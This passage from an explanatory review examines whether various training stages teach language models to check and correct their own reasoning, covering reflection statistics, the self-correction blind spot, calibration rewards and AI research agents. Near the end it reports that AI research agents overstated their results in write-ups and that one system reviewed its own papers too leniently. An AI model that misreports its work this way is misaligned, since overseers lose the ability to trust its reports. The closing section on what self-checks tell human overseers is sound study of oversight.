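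| Factual accuracy | average of factuality tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | average of safety tests | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The same 120-billion-parameter model judged quality in both training and testing, so some of the quality gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. A different, smaller model judged safety during training, and the larger model's test scores still showed a clear improvement.

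RL mattered less for safety when the researchers trained a model from scratch. Ordinary pre-training scored 85.2 on the safety tests, training on rewritten text without a judge scored 96.7, and the best version with a judge scored 97.5. The judge improved quality much more. Text from the version with a judge won 32.4% of comparisons with the original pre-trained model, compared with 1.6% for training on rewritten text alone.

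Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pre-training. Comparing 16 continuations in pairs takes 120 judgements for each passage. Comparing them all with a single reference took fewer judgements but worked less well. They argue that the slower speed is acceptable because computing power will keep growing while the supply of new text runs out.

### How much of the lead survives later training

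RL during pre-training is worth doing only if the benefit remains after the usual later training stages. Tan and colleagues tested this with a related method. A teacher model inserted thoughts into ordinary text, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate them. RL then rewarded the Llama model for thoughts that led to a continuation like the original. The table shows average scores on reasoning tests for this method and for RLP, before and after later training.

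| Model and method | Before later training: without → with early RL | After later training: without → with early RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, RLP | 30.9% → 36.0% | 39.9% → 42.5% |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 42.8% → 61.3% | 65.3% → 68.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, RL on inserted thoughts | 22.2% → 33.9% | 34.8% → 38.4% |

In the scores Hatamizadeh and colleagues report, the lead from RLP lasts through later training but shrinks. They write that the gains "compound" with later training, but the Nemotron model's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Later training would evidently have provided much of what early RL did, such as practice in writing out reasoning before answering. A lead of about three points may still be worth having, but it is much smaller than the scores before later training suggest.

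Inserting thoughts into the training text helped the Llama model more than early RL did. After the same later RL, the version trained on ordinary text averaged 16.5%, while the version trained to imitate text with inserted thoughts averaged 34.8%. Early RL added another 3.6 points.

### What the experiments measured about checking

None of these experiments measured how many wrong steps a model corrected or how many right steps it changed to wrong ones. The Harvard team scored only answers, as did Hatamizadeh and colleagues. Dong and colleagues measured reflection only by counting words such as "wait", though one of their examples shows the model comparing several possible next tokens.

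The written lines of play in the chess study are closer to backtracking. During RL, the two models that Shen and colleagues examined returned more often to lines they had already considered. They also became more likely to include the right move among their candidates and to choose the best candidate. But SFT had already taught them to list several lines from the same position, so going back was part of the format. The models remained poor at finding long solutions, and the researchers did not measure how often returning to an earlier line corrected a mistake.

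Self-Improving Pretraining leaves unsafe openings in place and trains the model to continue them safely. This resembles error correction because the model practises recovering from a bad start. However, the safety tests measured whether the resulting text was safe, not whether the model could find an error in its reasoning.

Tan and colleagues did measure self-verification in another part of their work. They trained models to follow each answer with a critique and a verdict. In the safety version, they added this training to the continued pre-training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which learned to critique its own text by imitating a stronger judge's critiques. They used an example only if exactly one of its two selected continuations was safe, because otherwise the model learned to give the same verdict every time.

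After about 100 steps, the model's safety verdicts on its own continuations matched the judge's roughly 89% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the continuations were safe. A more informative test of the verdicts' usefulness had the model use them to choose among eight continuations. Its choices were safe 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% when a judge about 86 times its size chose.

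For mathematics, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge its own solutions during both mid-training and later RL. Its average accuracy on four tests was 4.7 points higher than when the later training did not include these verdicts. Weighting a vote over eight answers by the verdicts added another 0.7 to 2.6 points over an ordinary majority vote.

These results show that a model can learn to judge its own output before the usual final stages of training. They do not show that starting early is better, which would require a comparison with a copy of the model that learned to make the same judgments only later. The judgments helped in choosing among finished answers, so a model could benefit from them without being able to correct a wrong answer.

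## Does visible checking make answers more reliable?

Most of the checks that reasoning models print with their answers confirm what the model has already written. Training on more checking seems to raise accuracy mainly by improving first answers. A reader who sees "let me verify this" three times may trust the result more, but counts of what these checks change give little support for that trust.

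### How often a second look changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Long solutions often reach an answer, continue, and reach an answer again. The researchers had a language model mark every line that gave a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample.

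More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because it includes every recheck of an answer that was already right. In another test, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first answer. This reduced token use by 30%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. Letting the model continue therefore removed about a fifth of its errors, or fewer if some of the accuracy loss came from the detector stopping it in the wrong place.

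When the model catches a slip before its first answer, Kang and colleagues' method also attributes the benefit to that answer, not to checking. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included these earlier checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They had GPT-5 label each step in solutions from four reasoning models, and found that reflection often made up at least a third of the steps. They divided reflection into rethinking, in which the model changes its approach, and rechecking, in which it verifies an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40% to 58% of reflections were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks found nothing wrong.

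The remaining 5% to 15% can still matter, since they would amount to one to three corrections in a solution with 20 rechecks. The models seem to place their checks badly, since both studies found more reflection on easier problems. Long and colleagues built a system that compares each new recheck with records of similar ones and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found an error. It reduced token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

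These counts come from finished models, so they don't separate the effects of different training stages. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern in models trained with RL and in models trained only to imitate other reasoning models, but those models also differ in size, data and design.

### Training on more reflection

Kang and colleagues then tested the effect of reflection in the training examples. They took solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them off after one, two, and so on up to six answers, to make six training sets. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the one with the least. They used each set for SFT on two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion.

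When the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, training on the set with the most reflection gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the set with the least. Better first answers contributed 3.75 of those points. Reflection after the first answer contributed only 0.3, although the models trained on the most reflection wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of it per solution. The researchers suggest that training on long solutions helps because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

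Most of those examples showed a model confirming a right answer, so they offered little practice at correcting a wrong one. Another experiment used five training sets built from the same set of about 6,000 problems. The share of examples in which a wrong answer later became right ranged from none to all, but changing it made no clear difference. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model. Qwen3-8B made the mistakes in the examples, so the experiment doesn't show what SFT on a model's own mistakes would do.

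Both experiments varied only the SFT data, so they can't show whether pre-training or RL teaches correction better. Another comparison isolates the effect of adding RL after SFT. In a seven-billion-parameter model, RL raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

This complicates Zhao and colleagues' argument that RL mainly improves a model's decisions about when to retry. In these two models, RL helped mainly by improving first answers. But both had learned to write long reflections before RL, and unlike SCoRe's models, neither received a special reward for improving an answer.

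### Missing an error in one's own reply

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise the error, or because it does not use an ability it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3". The model stopped without correcting the error when the error was in its own reply, but explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message.

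Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}$$

where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the share of problems the model gets right when the error is in its own reply, and $a_{\text{user}}$ is the share when the error is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. That is close to the average of 64.5% that Tsui found across 14 open models without reasoning training.

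Tsui planted these errors. The effect was much smaller with errors that models had made themselves. The models left most of those uncorrected, and when Tsui presented the uncorrected ones as a user's, the models still caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows the share of problems that some of the models solved when their own reply contained an error, with and without "Wait". It compares each model with a related reasoning model, which for Qwen3 is the same model with its thinking mode switched on.

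| Model | No added word | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Every reply in the test contained an error, as in Essential AI's experiment, so the test does not measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer. In ordinary solutions, where the text so far may be correct, inserting "Wait" by fixed rules lowered a base model's accuracy. Wang and Chen found that models also rarely recovered after some expressions of doubt they generated themselves, such as "Let's recheck". On trivia questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned answers after generating phrases such as "after careful consideration".

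The reasoning models in Tsui's test had little or no blind spot, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both SFT and RL, and the two Qwen3 modes use the same weights, so the gap between them cannot come from a difference in training.

SFT alone can remove much of the blind spot. Two Llama models that had learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a blind spot 84.1% smaller than comparable Llama models. Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76.0% by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. LoRA may have been enough here because the model only had to start using an ability it already had. In the retry-data experiments, where LoRA failed, the models had to learn correction from scratch. Tsui's fine-tuned model still recovered from only 36% of the planted errors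 in its own solutions to school word problems.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in ordinary SFT. The typical example in five common datasets contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning solutions, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This explains why SFT on corrections helps, but it doesn't show whether the same examples would work better in pre-training.

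The models also represent an error differently when it is in their own reply than when it is in the user's message. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two cases. When Tsui subtracted this average from the models' activations as they processed their own errors, two models corrected more of them. "Wait" barely changed the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

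### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If $J_t$ is the matrix that describes how step $t$ changes a small disturbance, the effect of $T$ steps is the product

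$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t$$

Its spectral radius $\rho$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, indicates whether repeated application makes disturbances grow. In a simple case, a disturbance that grows by 1% at each step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 1% falls to 37% of its original size. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1. They report a $\rho$ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for Llama-3-8B, and a $\rho$ of 0.74 and a blind spot of 7.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

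The theory is about errors that a model generates, so it does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. Tsui's models did not generate the planted error in either condition. The only difference was whether the conversation attributed the error to the user or to the model.

Petrova and Vejsiu's account of "Wait" has a further problem. In their theory, a word triggers correction if its strength exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. They put the strength of "Wait" at 0.243, which exceeds the threshold of 0.026 for $\rho = 0.95$. But by their own theorem, a model with that $\rho$ has no blind spot to remove. They write that RL must first reduce $\rho$ in models that do have one, whereas Tsui found that "Wait" worked on such models without any training.

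The paper also concludes that RL removes the blind spot and SFT on error-free examples does not. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, one of the two text models the paper labels as RL-trained, learned to reason through SFT on another model's solutions, so the results can't separate the effects of RL and SFT. Tsui's fine-tuning experiment also shows that SFT can work when the examples include corrections.

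### Backtracking in quantum field theory

A physics study separates RL from SFT more clearly. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the same set of easy problems, one through RL and the other through SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. Each model had to express its result as code, which a program ran to check the answer.

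The researchers counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 100 attempts at each of 80 new problems. They left out vaguer words such as "Hmm" and "Actually".

| | Before this training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Textbook problems solved | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Backtracking phrases per attempt | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
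| In right attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| In wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

RL hardly changed the total amount of backtracking, but more of it occurred in successful attempts. SFT reduced backtracking in both successful and failed attempts. Woodward and colleagues conclude that RL moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve.

Much of this shift could have happened without any change in how the model backtracks. Before RL, wrong attempts contained more backtracking than right ones, and RL turned some wrong attempts into right ones. If those newly successful attempts had contained as much backtracking as the average wrong attempt did before RL, the average for right attempts would have risen from 12.9 to about 17.9, which is about two thirds of the observed increase. Comparing attempts at problems that the model solved equally often before and after RL would help show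 whether the way it backtracks had changed.

More backtracking was not always associated with better results either. The SFT model backtracked least and solved more of the easy problems than any other model, but the RL model did better on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers.

The researchers also classified the major errors in wrong attempts at the 20 problems on which RL had helped most. Factual errors, such as misremembered physics or a misread question, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. Mathematical errors, including the algebra slips one might expect rechecking to catch, stayed about as common. This suggests that better recall explains more of the improvement than better checking does.

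The two copies had the same starting model and the same problems, so the experiment compares two later training methods. But the SFT solutions came from another model, so the source of the text changed along with the method. The starting model had also already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment did not test learning to backtrack in pre-training.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

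Even without correcting anything, a model could help its users by telling them how likely its answer is to be right. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Early evidence suggested that training after pre-training made a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with their accuracy. The two matched closely after pre-training but much less closely after later training. That later training included both imitation and RL based on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the decline. The report also predates the widespread use of RL with checkable answers on reasoning models.

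An ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to report its confidence honestly, because a confident guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), add a penalty for misplaced confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims certainty, it scores 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it states 60% confidence, it averages 0.36, the highest possible average for that answer. The model can still raise its score by finding an answer that is more likely to be right, since honest confidence in an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average.

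Damani and colleagues report that ordinary RL harmed calibration, while RL with their reward improved it without reducing accuracy. Because both methods are forms of RL, the difference comes from the reward rather than the training stage. The experiments on rewarded verification support the same conclusion.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without helping users find its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 90% confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

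### From known answers to open-ended work

Almost all the training described so far used problems whose answers a program could check. In research, a model has to judge whether a result is real, whether it answers the question and whether to give up on a method, and often no program can score those judgements.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as a human-designed one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups nevertheless overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already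 seen the human method.

A Princeton team tested a wider range of research skills. It gave an agent system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two new papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors then graded the results. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* article, the grades were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, and it caught fabricated claims in its own work. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, reviewed its own papers too leniently, and did not try another approach when a method failed. A lack of resources doesn't explain this last failure, because the system left much of its time and computing unused. These results suggest that checking particular facts may carry over to research more easily than judging the quality of the work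 as a whole.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) also reports systematic failures when models reflect on an open-ended task. One test checked whether a model's revision repeated the same kind of failure as its first attempt. A model can write a sensible criticism of its work and still repeat the mistake.

None of these studies compares models with and without training on checkable problems, so they can't show how much that training led models to check their work on other problems. They also can't separate the effects of different training stages, because their agents use finished commercial models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. High scores on those tests are weak evidence about checking on other kinds of tasks.

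### What a self-check tells a human overseer

The more often a model approves its own wrong answers, the less its approval should raise a supervisor's confidence. The seven-billion-parameter model that Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained to verify itself rejected only about a quarter of its wrong answers. About 87% of the answers it approved were right, compared with 83.6% of all its answers, so its approval should raise a supervisor's confidence by only three or four percentage points.

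Repeating the check may not make answers more reliable. If three checks each had an independent one-in-four chance of catching any wrong answer, about 92% of the answers that passed all three would be right. If every check missed the same wrong answers, the figure would stay at 87%, the same as after one check. Errors that come from a false belief are likely to be missed every time, because the model still holds the belief when it checks.

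Having a fresh copy of the model check the answer solves only part of the problem. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems could reduce the blind spot, because each agent would receive the others' output as if a user had written it. That should help with errors the model can recognise but doesn't correct in its own reply. But the models Tsui tested still missed about nine in ten of their natural errors when they appeared in a user's message.

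The written check may also differ from the process that produced the answer, since Woodward and colleagues note that visible reasoning need not match a model's internal computation exactly. Rewarding only the final answer can widen this gap, because it also reinforces checks that contributed nothing to a correct answer.

A check gives an overseer better evidence when its errors have different causes from the model's. A program can run the model's code on new inputs, a person can repeat a key experiment, and another model with different training may not share the model's false belief. The model's own check can still help by pointing to a specific line or calculation that the overseer can test without relying on the model's verdict.
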